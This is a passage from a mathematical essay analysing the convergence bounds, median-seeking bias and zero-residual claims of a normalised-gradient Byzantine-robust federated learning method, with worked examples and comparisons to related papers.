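The theorem therefore guarantees nothing better than 8(σ + θ), even in a fully honest federation.

### A tighter residual

A different inequality avoids the two cases altogether. For any vector a and any non-zero vector g,

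⟨a, g/‖g‖⟩ ≥ ‖a‖ − 2‖g − a‖.

Bolatov and colleagues prove it while analysing Byz-NSGDM, a method that normalises only the aggregated vector. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write a as (a − g) + g. The dot product becomes ⟨a − g, g/‖g‖⟩ + ‖g‖.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at least −‖g − a‖.
3. By the triangle inequality, ‖g‖ is at least ‖a‖ − ‖g − a‖.

Applying this to each honest client, with a as the true gradient and g as the client's upload, gives

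E⟨∇F, G⟩ ≥ (2C − 1)‖∇F‖ − 2C(σ + θ).

Summing over the rounds as before leads to

A ≤ (F(w(0)) − F(w(T))) / ((2C − 1) Σ η_t) + L Σ η_t² / (2(2C − 1) Σ η_t) + 2C(σ + θ)/(2C − 1).

The application to Fed-NGA is an elementary derivation, not taken from a paper. It needs the same assumptions as Theorem 3.7 and does not need ρ. The table compares the two residuals as multiples of σ + θ.

| Byzantine share | Honest share C | Best ρ | Residual from Theorem 3.7 | Tighter residual |
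|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 5 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 10 | 120 | 6 |

The tighter residual is smaller by a factor of 4/(2C − 1), which is 20 when attackers hold 40% of the weight. The other two terms of the bound are also smaller than in Theorem 3.7 at its best ρ, by a factor of 2C + 1.

Most of the difference comes from how the original proof treats long errors. At a 40% share the best ρ is 10, so the proof assumes the worst direction for any honest upload whose error exceeds a tenth of the gradient's length, even though an error just over a tenth can turn the upload by only about 6°. The proof's bound for short errors is also looser than necessary. It combines the smallest possible dot product with the longest possible upload, but the dot product is smallest when the error points against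 the gradient, which shortens the upload.

### What the residual depends on

In the tighter formula, 2C − 1 is the margin by which honest weight exceeds Byzantine weight. As this margin shrinks, the same disagreement among honest clients allows a larger residual gradient. The attackers add no separate error, so if σ and θ were both zero, the residual would be zero at any Byzantine share below one half, and the attackers could only slow training.

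Larger batches reduce σ but not θ. For example, if σ and θ are equal at first, increasing the batch a hundredfold reduces the residual by only 45%.

Even with no attackers, the residual is 2(σ + θ). Plain averaging has no such error. Because it is unbiased, its expected dot product with the true gradient is ‖∇F‖². Minibatch noise then affects only the η² term, which a falling learning rate removes, and θ does not appear. Dividing each upload by its own length stops the errors from cancelling, so the expected aggregate can point away from the gradient. Normalisation therefore causes the extra error, and attackers make it larger.

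Bolatov and colleagues obtain a residual of 4κζ for Byz-NSGDM, where κ is the constant of the robust aggregation rule and ζ measures data heterogeneity. The residual does not include sampling noise because the workers average their gradients over many rounds. However, the rest of the bound falls only like 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

### How close the bound is to the worst case

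Minibatch noise alone can mislead the normalised mean, even when every client is honest. Suppose all clients have the same data and the model has one parameter, whose minibatch gradient is very slightly negative just over half the time and 2 otherwise. The true gradient and the noise σ are then both about 1, but more than half of the normalised uploads are −1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way on average. A proof that uses only σ and θ therefore cannot guarantee progress for every gradient longer than cσ, where c is a fixed constant below 1. The tighter formula gives a bound of 2σ here, which is within a factor of two of this limit.

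More specific assumptions reduce the error further. If honest clients use all their data, σ is zero and every honest upload lies within θ of the true gradient. When the gradient is longer than θ, the angle between them is at most arcsin(θ/‖∇F‖). By the alignment inequality, the guaranteed component along the gradient is then positive as long as

‖∇F‖ > θC / √(2C − 1).

If the gradient stayed above this length by a fixed margin, every sufficiently short step would reduce the loss by an amount proportional to η. Since the steps add up to infinity, the loss would fall without limit, which is impossible for a loss that has a minimum. The gradient must therefore come arbitrarily close to this length, or drop below it, at some point in training.

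In the other special case, all clients have the same data and the minibatch noise is perpendicular to the gradient, as it nearly is in a large model. If σ is the length of that noise, the guaranteed expected component is positive as long as

‖∇F‖ > σ(1 − C) / √(2C − 1).

(Both formulas are elementary consequences of the alignment inequality.)

| Byzantine share | Gradient length where the guarantee ends, full gradients | Gradient length where the guarantee ends, perpendicular noise |
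|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 θ | 0 |
| 10% | 1.01 θ | 0.11 σ |
| 20% | 1.03 θ | 0.26 σ |
| 30% | 1.11 θ | 0.47 σ |
| 40% | 1.34 θ | 0.89 σ |

These lengths bound the shortest gradient reached during training, whereas the residuals in the earlier table bound an average over all rounds. The average can be larger because it includes rounds in which the gradient was short and the attackers pushed the loss back up. Still, the comparison suggests that data heterogeneity is harder to eliminate than sampling noise. With perpendicular noise and no attackers, sampling noise leaves no error, while data heterogeneity leaves an error of up to θ.

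The general bounds allow for worst-case noise, so they need very large batches to be useful. Suppose the clients' data are alike and the gradient noise scale is 10,000 images, the figure used earlier for CIFAR10. A residual of kσ is then shorter than the current gradient only if each client's batch is larger than 10,000k² images. Without attackers, this means 640,000 images for Theorem 3.7 and 40,000 for the tighter bound. With 40% attackers, Theorem 3.7 needs 144 million images and the tighter bound needs 360,000, although the whole CIFAR10 training set has only 50,000. The calculation with perpendicular noise required only 8,000 images at that share of attackers. The theorem is sound but provides almost no useful guarantee for a typical neural-network run, and tightening the constant only partly solves this.

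Zuo and colleagues have another theorem, based on directional bounds, that leaves no residual error. Its assumptions restrict the directions of honest gradients much more strongly, especially near a stationary point.

### The abandoned strongly convex theorem

The 2024 version also contained a theorem for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction and therefore have a single minimum w*. Zuo and colleagues followed the model's distance from w* instead of its loss. Besides strong convexity, smoothness and a directional bound θ′, they assumed that no client's gradient is ever longer than some constant Γ. From these assumptions they derived

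‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ (1 − γη_t)‖w(t) − w*‖² + η_t²,

where γ = 2((μ + L − Lθ′)C − L)/Γ has to be positive. With a constant η, the squared distance shrinks by a fixed proportion per round until it is of order η/γ.

No loss on an unbounded parameter space can satisfy both assumptions everywhere. Strong convexity implies that ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖, so the gradient grows without limit as the model moves away from the minimum w*. Its norm can be below Γ only within a distance Γ/μ of w*.

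This particular fault is repairable. Inside a ball of radius r around w*, smoothness limits the global gradient to Lr, which can replace Γ. If γ is still positive, sufficiently short steps keep the model inside the ball, because the recursion never lets the distance exceed r. (This repair is an elementary argument and not part of the paper.)

The condition on γ is a more serious weakness. Even if the clients' gradients all point in the same direction, the condition requires a Byzantine share below μ/(L + μ). This is about 1% for a loss whose curvature is 100 times greater in its steepest direction than in its flattest. Zuo and colleagues gave the limit as L/(L + μ), or 99% in this example, but that is the honest share the theorem requires. They made a similar error in their limit on heterogeneity without attackers, which they stated as θ′ < (L + μ)/L, whereas the formula requires θ′ < μ/L.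 In the same example, the correct limit would allow honest gradients to differ in direction from the global one by only about 0.6°.

The limit is so strict because the gradient of an elongated bowl can be almost perpendicular to the direction of its minimum. Attackers then need little weight to stop the model from getting closer. The limit μ/(L + μ) also follows from the alignment inequality if the direction away from the minimum replaces the true gradient. When honest gradients lie within an angle φ of that direction, the tolerated share is cos φ/(1 + cos φ), and strong convexity and smoothness guarantee that cos φ is at least μ/L. A sharper standard inequality for strongly convex functions gives cos φ ≥ 2√(μL)/(μ + L), which would raise the tolerated share from 1% to about 17% in this example.

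The 2024 version also claimed that, with decreasing step sizes, the squared distance tends to zero as fast as the product of the factors 1 − γη_t. This ignores the η_t² term that each round adds. For the schedule above, the accumulated effect of these terms shrinks only about as fast as η_t/γ, so the proven rate is roughly 1/T^(1/2+δ), much slower than the product.

The experiments did not test this theorem either. Zuo and colleagues treated a network with three fully connected layers as their strongly convex example. A strongly convex loss has at most one minimum, but swapping two hidden units of such a network, together with their connections, generally gives a different parameter vector with the same loss. The network's minimum is therefore generally not unique.

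Zuo and colleagues revised the paper in September and October 2025, and the NeurIPS version covers only non-convex losses. Little was lost, because the general bound already applies to strongly convex functions. The distance to the minimum is at most ‖∇F(w)‖/μ, so the tighter residual implies that the average expected distance eventually falls to at most

2C(σ + θ) / (μ(2C − 1)),

apart from an amount that tends to zero. This holds for every Byzantine share below one half, however elongated the bowl is, and does not require bounded gradients.

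## The bias that appears when clients hold different data

The convergence bound limits how large the gradient can remain, but it does not show where training stops. For simple losses, we can calculate that point exactly, and it can be far from the minimum even when every client is honest and uses all its data.

### A vote that settles at the median

Suppose the model has a single parameter w and client m's loss is (w − c_m)²/2, which is smallest at w = c_m. The client's gradient is w − c_m. Dividing it by its length gives +1 if w is above c_m and −1 if w is below. If all clients have equal weight, the average of these normalised gradients is zero when as many of the c_m lie above w as below it. This happens at the median of the c_m, whereas the global loss is smallest at their mean.

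Suppose five clients have c_m = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. (This example and the calculations on it below are elementary and don't come from a paper.) Training stops at 2, while the true minimiser is 4. At w = 2 the third client's gradient is zero and the other four normalised gradients cancel, although the global gradient is −2. A server that started at the true minimiser would leave it, because four clients would push w down and only one would push it up. If the last client moved from 14 to 1,000, the minimiser would move to 201.2 and training would still stop at 2. This insensitivity to gradient size stops an attacker from dragging the model away, but it also stops an honest client from influencing the model in proportion to its loss.

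Median-based rules have this bias too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, 2019) ran sign voting and the coordinate-wise median on three such losses with minimisers at 1, 2 and 10. Both methods drove the median gradient to about zero while the true gradient stayed constant. They also proved that, with an odd number of clients, the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient, so both methods move towards the same resting point. Their convergence bounds include the gap between the median and mean gradients, and they constructed a problem on which that gap never closes.

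With an even number of clients, the model can come to rest anywhere in an interval. Shulgin and colleagues give the example of two clients with minimisers at 3 and −3. If training starts at w = 2, the gradients are −1 and 5, their unit vectors cancel, and the model never moves towards the minimum at 0. An attacker with any weight at all can then push the model to 3 or −3, because the honest clients' unit vectors cancel everywhere in between.

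The error can be almost as large as the data heterogeneity θ. With 51 clients at 0 and 49 at 1, training stops at 0, where the global gradient has length 0.49 and θ is 0.51. A tighter proof therefore could not remove the residual of up to θ that the alignment inequality allows without attackers.

The bias arises because the server normalises the clients' gradients before adding them. Normalising the average instead leaves its direction unchanged, and Khirirat, Sadiev and colleagues (2024) prove in *Error Feedback under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* that a method that does this converges however much the clients' data differ. However, normalising only the average gives no protection against a client that sends a huge vector.

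Clipping each upload at a fixed length c causes a milder form of the bias. For the five clients, training stops at 2 with c = 2, at 2.75 with c = 5 and at the true minimiser with c = 10, the length of the longest honest gradient at that point. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) notes that the average of clipped updates becomes more biased as the threshold falls. Adapting the threshold to the gradients does not necessarily help. In an example from Shulgin's *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), half the examples in the data have their minimum at −r and half at 0, and the overall minimiser is −r/2, but training with clipping at the median gradient length can settle at 0.

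### Attackers move the resting point to another quantile

Now let attackers with total weight 1 − C always vote to raise w. Let q be the share of honest weight whose c_m lies below w. Those honest clients vote to lower w and the rest vote to raise it, so the normalised mean is

G = C(q − (1 − q)) − (1 − C).

Setting this to zero gives

q = 1/(2C).

Training therefore stops at the 1/(2C) quantile of the honest values instead of their median. If the attackers vote to lower w, it stops at the 1 − 1/(2C) quantile. Chen and colleagues describe the strongest attack on median-based training in the same way. The attackers all send extreme values on one side, which shifts the median to a different honest value in the ordered list.

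The last column of the table assumes that the honest values follow a normal distribution, whose mean and median coincide. (The derivation and the table are elementary.)

| Byzantine share | Quantile where training stops | Distance from the honest mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
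| 49% | 98.0% | 2.06 |

The quantile reaches 100% when attackers hold half the weight. Once w exceeds every honest value, the honest clients pull it back with total weight C and the attackers push it away with weight 1 − C, so attackers with more than half the weight can drive the model away without limit. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can change the estimate arbitrarily. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) shows that, for large samples, the breakdown point is one half for the geometric median and lower for more extreme quantiles. For an ordinary 90th percentile, it is 10%.

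A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the error stays finite. The size of the error depends on how the honest values are spread. If they are skewed, the median is biased even without attackers, and any shift the attackers cause is added to that bias. Suppose the honest values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Without attackers, training stops at the median, 0.69. Attackers with a 20% share can lower this to 0.47 by pushing down. Pushing up would move it to 0.98 and almost remove the bias, so competent attackers would push in the direction in which the median already errs.

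### Several parameters and the geometric median

With more parameters, let client m's loss be ‖w − c_m‖²/2, where w and c_m are vectors. The normalised gradient is (w − c_m)/‖w − c_m‖, which is also the gradient of the distance ‖w − c_m‖. Training with the normalised mean then minimises the weighted sum of distances

Σ α_m ‖w − c_m‖,

and its minimum is the geometric median of the c_m. As a server rule, the geometric median combines the uploads of a single round. Here the median is of the clients' preferred models, and training approaches it over many rounds although no round computes a median.

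Attackers who always push in one direction add a constant vector to the sum of honest unit vectors. The point at which such a sum is zero is a geometric quantile, a notion that *Extremal behaviour and convergence rates for sample-based geometric quantiles* (2023) traces to Chaudhuri (1996) and that reduces to the ordinary quantile in one dimension. *A universal robustification procedure* (2022) writes the condition as

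Σ (x_i − y)/‖x_i − y‖ + ku = 0

for k points x_i and a vector u shorter than one. Relative to the honest weight, the attackers' push has length (1 − C)/C. This is below one exactly when they hold less than half the total.

A single parameter under attack always stays within the range of honest values, but several parameters may not. Let half the honest weight prefer (0, 1) and half (0, −1), so that everyone agrees on 0 for the first parameter. Attackers push along that parameter. At the point (x, 0), each honest unit vector has a first component of x/√(1 + x²), and the forces balance at

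x = (1 − C)/√(2C − 1).

With 40% attackers, training stops at (0.89, 0). The honest clients' disagreement about the second parameter has weakened their joint defence of the first, because most of each unit vector goes into the disagreement. Perpendicular minibatch noise weakens honest uploads in the same way, and the factor is the one that marked the end of the guarantee under such noise. (This too is an elementary calculation.)

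### Unequal curvature and the missing objective

The clients' losses so far had the same curvature in every direction. With different curvatures, the true minimum gives more weight to clients whose losses rise steeply, while normalisation ignores steepness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, give an example with three losses of one parameter:

(x − 4)²/2, (2x − 1)²/2 and (6x + 1)²/2.

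The three clients' minimisers are 4, 1/2 and −1/6, and their curvatures are 1, 4 and 36. Their gradients sum to 41x, so the true minimum is at 0. Training stops instead at 1/2, the median of the minimisers, whether the server clips every gradient to length 1 or uses the normalised mean. The average gradient at that point is still 6.8.

In one dimension, the average of the clients' signs is the slope of a function, the average distance to the clients' minimisers. With several parameters, the average of the normalised gradients is usually not the gradient of any function. We can check this with the Jacobian, the matrix of a vector field's partial derivatives. If the field is the gradient of a smooth function, its Jacobian contains that function's second derivatives and is symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter.

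For one client with gradient g, let u = g/‖g‖ and let A be the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Differentiating u gives

J = (I − uuᵀ)A / ‖g‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the component along u, because a unit vector can turn but cannot lengthen. J is symmetric only if uuᵀA = Auuᵀ. Applying both sides to u shows that Au must then be a multiple of u, so the gradient must be an eigenvector of A. The same condition holds for a clipped gradient wherever clipping is active, because it is then a fixed multiple of u.

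A loss of (w₁² + 2w₂²)/2 violates the condition at most points. At w = (2, 1) its gradient is (2, 2) and

J = [ 0.177  −0.354 ; −0.177  0.354 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The two off-diagonal entries differ. If the other clients have equally curved losses, their Jacobians are symmetric and cannot cancel the difference, so the average is not the gradient of anything. Several clients with elongated losses could cancel each other's asymmetry only by coincidence.

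This hardly matters for a single client, because its unit vector still points along its own gradient, so short steps still lower its loss. It becomes a problem when the server adds unit vectors from clients whose gradient lengths vary differently as the model's parameters change. Training then follows an update rule that doesn't minimise any stated objective, so there is no substitute loss that the server could monitor or an auditor could inspect to see whose interests the model serves. The Fed-NGA proof avoids the problem by tracking the original loss F, which is why it ends with a residual error.

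*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves a similar result for a standard model, softmax regression with three or more classes. On a region where clipping is active, the clipped gradient of one example is not the gradient of any function. Models whose loss depends on the parameters only through one weighted sum of the inputs, such as two-class logistic regression, are an exception. An example's gradient then always lies along its input vector, and clipping only flattens the steep ends of its loss. This exception applies when the server clips each example's gradient, as in private training. A federated client averages over many examples before the server normalises, so its gradient does not always lie along one fixed line.

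The same paper shows that this objective can be a poor one. It constructs a logistic-regression dataset on which clipping gradients to less than a quarter of the maximum gradient length leaves an excess loss that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

### Skewed minibatch noise

Random minibatch sampling can bias a single client's upload in the same way that differences between clients can bias the server's average. Each possible batch has its own gradient, and normalisation scales them all to the same length. The client's expected upload is therefore an average of unit vectors, which may not point in the direction of its full gradient.

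Skewed noise can reverse the expected step, as in the earlier one-parameter examples. *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization* (2022) gives an example in which the reversal depends on the gradient's length. With numbers filled in, suppose the noise is +6 with probability 1/3 and −3 with probability 2/3. Whenever the true gradient is positive but shorter than 3, the expected vote is −1/3, so the model moves the wrong way on average. Repeating the draw over many clients or rounds does not help, because every draw has the same bias.

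The bias disappears at a stationary point if the noise is symmetric, meaning that ξ and −ξ are equally likely. Let a = ∇F + ξ and b = ∇F − ξ be such a pair of uploads. Since a + b = 2∇F,

⟨∇F, a/‖a‖ + b/‖b‖⟩ = ½(‖a‖ + ‖b‖)(1 + cos(a, b)).

The right-hand side is never negative, so the expected unit vector never points against the gradient. The right-hand side is zero only if a and b point in exactly opposite directions. This requires noise parallel to the gradient and longer than it, which is very unlikely in a model with many parameters. The same argument applies to differences between clients. If the five clients preferred 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median and mean would both be 2. The bias therefore depends on how lopsided the disagreement is, while θ measures only the size of the disagreement.

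Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, proved a related result for clipping, with a bound proportional to the probability that the noise is shorter than a quarter of the threshold. That probability goes to zero as the threshold does, so the bound does not extend to normalisation, though the identity above does. They also projected the gradients of individual examples onto random planes while training on two real datasets. The projected gradients were lopsided at the start but soon looked symmetric. Random projections of high-dimensional data often look symmetric even when the data are not, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. In each case, the examples also came from one pooled dataset rather than from clients with different populations.

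Larger batches make skewed noise more symmetric. Suppose a client's examples x follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the loss is (w − x)²/2. Training stops at the median of the batch averages, which is about 1/(3b) below the true mean for batches of b examples. The error is 0.31 for single examples, 0.033 for batches of 10 and 0.0033 for batches of 100. The noise level σ shrinks only like 1/√b. The worst-case residual is proportional to σ, so for ordinary skewed noise it overstates the bias more and more as the batch grows.

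Noise can even reduce the bias caused by different data. Return to the clients at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, and add other parameters in which each upload has symmetric noise of length s. The expected vote of client m on w is then

(w − c_m)/√((w − c_m)² + s²).

When s is much longer than the differences between clients, this is nearly proportional to w − c_m, as in plain averaging. The next table shows where training stops, along with the range over which attackers with 10% of the weight can move that point. (These values are elementary numerical solutions.)

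| Noise length s | Stops at, without attackers | Range that 10% attackers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.0 to 4.8 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

The true minimiser is 4. Noise brings training closer to it but also gives attackers more control, because most of the unit length of honest uploads is noise. A larger batch reduces the noise, which improves resistance to attack but exposes more of the bias between clients.

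An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the first half of this trade-off. They trained a two-layer network by sign voting on five machines, each holding 100 images of only one or two digits. When the machines used full local gradients, training stalled while the true gradient was still large. Sampling minibatches instead made the true gradient small. They suggest that the randomness may also have helped by letting the model explore, so a smaller gap between median and mean may not fully explain the improvement.

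### Which clients lose

Dividing a gradient by its length is the same as multiplying the client's weight by 1/‖g_m‖. A client whose gradient is 100 times longer than another's loses 99% of its relative weight. Long gradients usually come from clients whose data the model fits poorly, so normalisation reduces the influence of the clients that most need the model to improve. The five-client example shows the effect on each client's loss.

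| Client's preferred value | Loss at 2, where training stops | Loss at 4, the true minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 72 | 50 |
| Average | 15 | 13 |

Three clients gain, one is unaffected, and the client with unusual data does worse. Whether this is unfair depends on the federation's goal. A median can be a reasonable compromise among clients with equal claims, but the server set out to minimise the average loss, which is a different objective.

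In a model with many parameters, a minority keeps some influence. Suppose that clients with 90% of the honest weight have optimal models scattered at distance r around a common centre, in directions perpendicular to the minority's, and that the other 10% share an optimal model very far away. The minority's unit vectors then all point in nearly the same direction and shift the resting point by about 0.11r, however far away their optimal model is. Attackers with a 10% share would cause the same shift. A server that uses only gradient directions cannot distinguish a hospital with rare patients from an attacker that pushes steadily one way, so any added protection against the attacker also reduces the hospital's influence.

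Clients that the model already fits well lower the Byzantine share that can be tolerated. Their minibatch gradients are mostly noise. If that noise is symmetric, it cancels on average and does not turn the expected aggregate away from the other clients' direction, but these clients still count towards the honest share while contributing almost nothing to the alignment R. If they hold 70% of the honest weight and the remaining 30% agrees perfectly, R is 0.3 and the tolerated Byzantine share falls to 23%.

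Tests on neural networks show harm that varies greatly with the setting. When Chen and colleagues spread the full MNIST dataset over ten machines with one or two digits each, sign voting without added noise gave very poor training and test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues clipped each client's update to half the average update length, which probably left many updates with the same length. They added no privacy noise, so clipping was the only change. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, they report these drops in accuracy:

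| Dataset | Evenly mixed data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.19% | 3.60% |
| CIFAR10 | 4.83% | 7.30% |

Clipping reduced accuracy more when clients' data differed, but it also reduced accuracy on evenly mixed CIFAR10 data. The drop was negligible for some architectures, a result attributed to client updates becoming similar despite the different data. If all updates have about the same length, normalising them changes little beyond the step size. Both studies measured overall accuracy, which can hide a large drop for a few clients, and neither tested the normalised mean itself.

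### When ignoring length helps

A long gradient can come from a mistake rather than a client's real need for a large change to the model. If the fifth client's 14 is a misplaced decimal point for 1.4, the correct minimiser is 1.48. Normalised training stops at 2, much closer to the correct value than the plain average's 4. If a client adds up the loss over its 1,000 examples instead of averaging it, its gradient points the right way but is 1,000 times too long, and normalisation corrects this completely.

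Zuo and colleagues argue more broadly that normalisation can alleviate data heterogeneity even without attackers, and they cite earlier work in which it reduces the effect of heavy-tailed noise. Such noise occasionally produces gradients so long that its variance may be infinite. In plain gradient descent, one of these gradients can move the model far in the wrong direction, whereas a normalised step is never longer than η. Their convergence theorem still holds when the variance is infinite, although they do not emphasise this, because its noise bound σ limits the average length of the noise rather than the average squared length. The usual analysis of plain averaging requires a finite variance.

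Even without such extremes, the median can be the more accurate estimate. If the clients are a random sample from a larger population with symmetric preferences, their median and mean estimate the same value. In large samples, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's if preferences are normally distributed, but half the mean's if they follow the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. These standard results depend on symmetry. If preferences are skewed, the median estimates a different value from the mean, and adding clients makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

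Shulgin quantifies the trade-off between noise and bias for a method that clips the longest gradients, a fraction h of them, in each round. He assumes that the noise has a finite average when raised to a power q between 1 and 2, where q = 2 means finite variance and smaller values allow heavier tails. In his bound, the noise part is proportional to h^(−(2−q)/q) and the bias part to h^(2−2/q). For q = 1.5, clipping 10% of gradients instead of 1% divides the noise part by about 2.2 and multiplies the bias part by about 4.6. For q = 2, more clipping adds bias without reducing the noise part. Shorter steps also shrink the noise part but do not change the bias part, so heavy clipping is easiest to justify early in training, when steps are long.

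## Can the error vanish? The zero-residual claim and the impossibility results

The residual error in Theorem 3.7 and the biased resting points both arise because honest clients disagree. Zuo and colleagues' Theorem 3.9, which is based on directional bounds, leaves no residual error even though clients' data may differ. Other researchers have proved that no method can achieve this in general. The results are compatible because the assumptions of Theorem 3.9 exclude almost all disagreement among honest clients near a stationary point.

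### Theorem 3.9

Let

K = (2 − θ′²/2 − σ′)C − 1,

which is the guaranteed component from the alignment inequality. If K is positive, the average expected gradient length A, weighted by the learning rates as before, satisfies

A ≤ (F(w(0)) − F(w(T))) / (K Σ η_t) + L Σ η_t² / (2K Σ η_t).

With the falling learning rate used for Theorem 3.7, both terms tend to zero at the rate 1/T^(1/2−δ).

The two proofs differ in one step. In Theorem 3.7, an honest upload can be wrong by a fixed distance, which exceeds the length of the true gradient once that gradient is short enough. The directional bounds limit the error to a fixed fraction of the gradient's length, so the expected dot product of the gradient and the aggregate is at least K‖∇F(w)‖ in every round. Attackers and disagreement then only slow training. For example, with a 20% Byzantine share, θ′ = 0.5 and σ′ = 0.2, K is 0.34, and the bound is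 about three times what it would be with perfect agreement and no attackers.

### The argument for directional bounds

Zuo and colleagues argue that a gradient's direction matters more than its length, because the learning rate can compensate for the length. They also compare the ordinary bounds with the directional ones. If two vectors both have lengths greater than one, scaling them to unit length brings them closer together, so the ordinary bounds also limit the directional distances. If both are shorter than one, scaling usually moves them apart. Since gradients tend to be long early in training, Zuo and colleagues expect the directional bounds to hold then and the ordinary bounds to be more suitable later. They suggest alternating between the two sets of assumptions. In their conclusion, they list the assumptions as a limitation and say that a zero residual may require more general ones.

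The length that matters for the global gradient is θ, because below it the ordinary bound no longer restricts the clients' directions. A length of one has no special meaning here, because multiplying the loss by 100 makes every gradient 100 times longer without changing any direction.

Alternating between the assumptions does not produce a zero residual either. The zero-residual claim concerns the end of training, when Zuo and colleagues would switch to the ordinary bounds, which leave a residual error.

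### What the assumption implies near a stationary point

Since C is at most one, K can be positive only if θ′²/2 + σ′ is below one. This requires θ′ < √2, so every honest client's full gradient must stay less than 90° from the global gradient. With a 30% Byzantine share and no sampling noise, the limit falls to about 65°.

Suppose for now that F is the average loss of the honest clients only, so that ∇F = Σ (α_m/C)∇F_m, summed over those clients. Let u be the unit vector along ∇F, and let c = 1 − θ′²/2, which is positive. The directional bound then gives

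⟨∇F_m, u⟩ ≥ c‖∇F_m‖

for every honest client. Taking the weighted average over the honest clients turns the left-hand side into ⟨∇F, u⟩, which is ‖∇F‖. Therefore

Σ (α_m/C)‖∇F_m‖ ≤ ‖∇F‖ / c.

Now let w approach an isolated stationary point w* of F. The right-hand side tends to zero and the gradients are continuous, so ∇F_m(w*) must be zero for every honest client. (This proof and the examples below are elementary and come from no paper.)

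At a stationary point, clients' gradients can normally cancel without each being zero. Here every honest client's gradient must be zero, so the model is also a stationary point for each honest client training alone. Requiring the bound only at the points that training visits does not avoid this conclusion, because if ‖∇F‖ tends to zero along the path, the inequality forces every honest client's gradient to do the same.

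Even a tiny difference between clients can violate the assumption. Suppose two clients have losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w − 1.01)²/2. Between 1 and 1.01 their gradients point in opposite directions, so one of them points against the average, which makes θ′ equal to 2.

A shared minimum is necessary but not sufficient for the theorem to apply. Suppose half the clients have the loss (w₁² + 100w₂²)/2 and the other half have (100w₁² + w₂²)/2. Every client's loss is minimised at w = 0, but a client's gradient can be 79° from the average gradient. The theorem then holds only for a Byzantine share of up to about 17%, even with full gradients.

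### Data held by Byzantine clients

The proof so far leaves out the Byzantine clients' data, which Zuo and colleagues include in the global loss. They introduce their assumptions as applying to honest clients but state the directional heterogeneity bound for all clients. If the bound does cover all clients, the same calculation shows that the gradient on every client's data, including the Byzantine clients', must vanish at w*.

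If the bound covers only honest clients, their gradients no longer have to add up to zero at w*, because the gradients on the Byzantine clients' data can balance them. At an ordinary minimum, however, the global gradient points in opposite directions on opposite sides. Let a and −a be its limiting directions as w approaches w* from two such sides, and let g be an honest client's gradient at w*. The directional bound requires both

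⟨g, a⟩ ≥ c‖g‖ and −⟨g, a⟩ ≥ c‖g‖.

Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c‖g‖, so g is zero again.

The only exceptions are stationary points at which the loss flattens without reaching a minimum. For example, suppose the honest share is 0.8, every honest loss has slope w² + 1, and the loss on the Byzantine clients' data has slope w² − 4. The global slope is then w², which is zero at w = 0, where every honest loss still has a slope of 1. The honest and global gradients point in the same direction everywhere else, so θ′ is zero.

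### Minibatch noise must vanish too

The sampling bound σ′ leads to a similar restriction. Suppose a client's full gradient vanishes at w* but its minibatch gradients there are symmetric noise, with n and −n equally likely. Just beside w*, the full gradient is very short but still has some direction v, while the minibatch gradients are almost the same as at w*. After scaling n to unit length, the triangle inequality gives

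‖n − v‖ + ‖−n − v‖ ≥ 2.

The average directional distance is therefore at least one for every such pair. The theorem requires σ′ < 1, so it cannot apply if every minibatch has some noise at w*. At an ordinary minimum of the client's loss, this holds even without symmetry, because v takes opposite values on opposite sides.

σ′ is at least the probability that a minibatch has a non-zero gradient at w*. With a 20% Byzantine share and no differences between clients, σ′ has to be below 0.75. If each batch contains 32 independently drawn examples, at most about 4% of all examples can have non-zero gradients, unless gradients within a batch cancel. The model therefore has to fit nearly every example perfectly.

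### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers clients that hold identical data and compute full gradients. Zuo and colleagues describe this case as full-batch training on data from the same distribution, but sharing a distribution is not sufficient. Finite samples from one distribution have slightly different losses, so their gradients can point in opposite directions near the minimum of the average loss.

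It can also cover overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data perfectly. A perfect fit is plausible for large networks trained until their training loss is almost zero, but impossible when clients' data conflict. If two phone users always type different words after the same beginning, a shared keyboard model that cannot distinguish between the users cannot fit both.

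Zuo and colleagues say they are the first to prove a zero residual for a Byzantine-resistant federated method, but Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, had already proved one for robust aggregation with worker momentum. They assumed that the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is at most B²‖∇F‖², which also forces every honest gradient to vanish at a stationary point. Their theorem requires B² to be below 1/(60kδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and k is a constant of the aggregation rule. With k = 1 and a 10% share, B must be below 0.41. They argue that overparameterisation makes such an assumption realistic.

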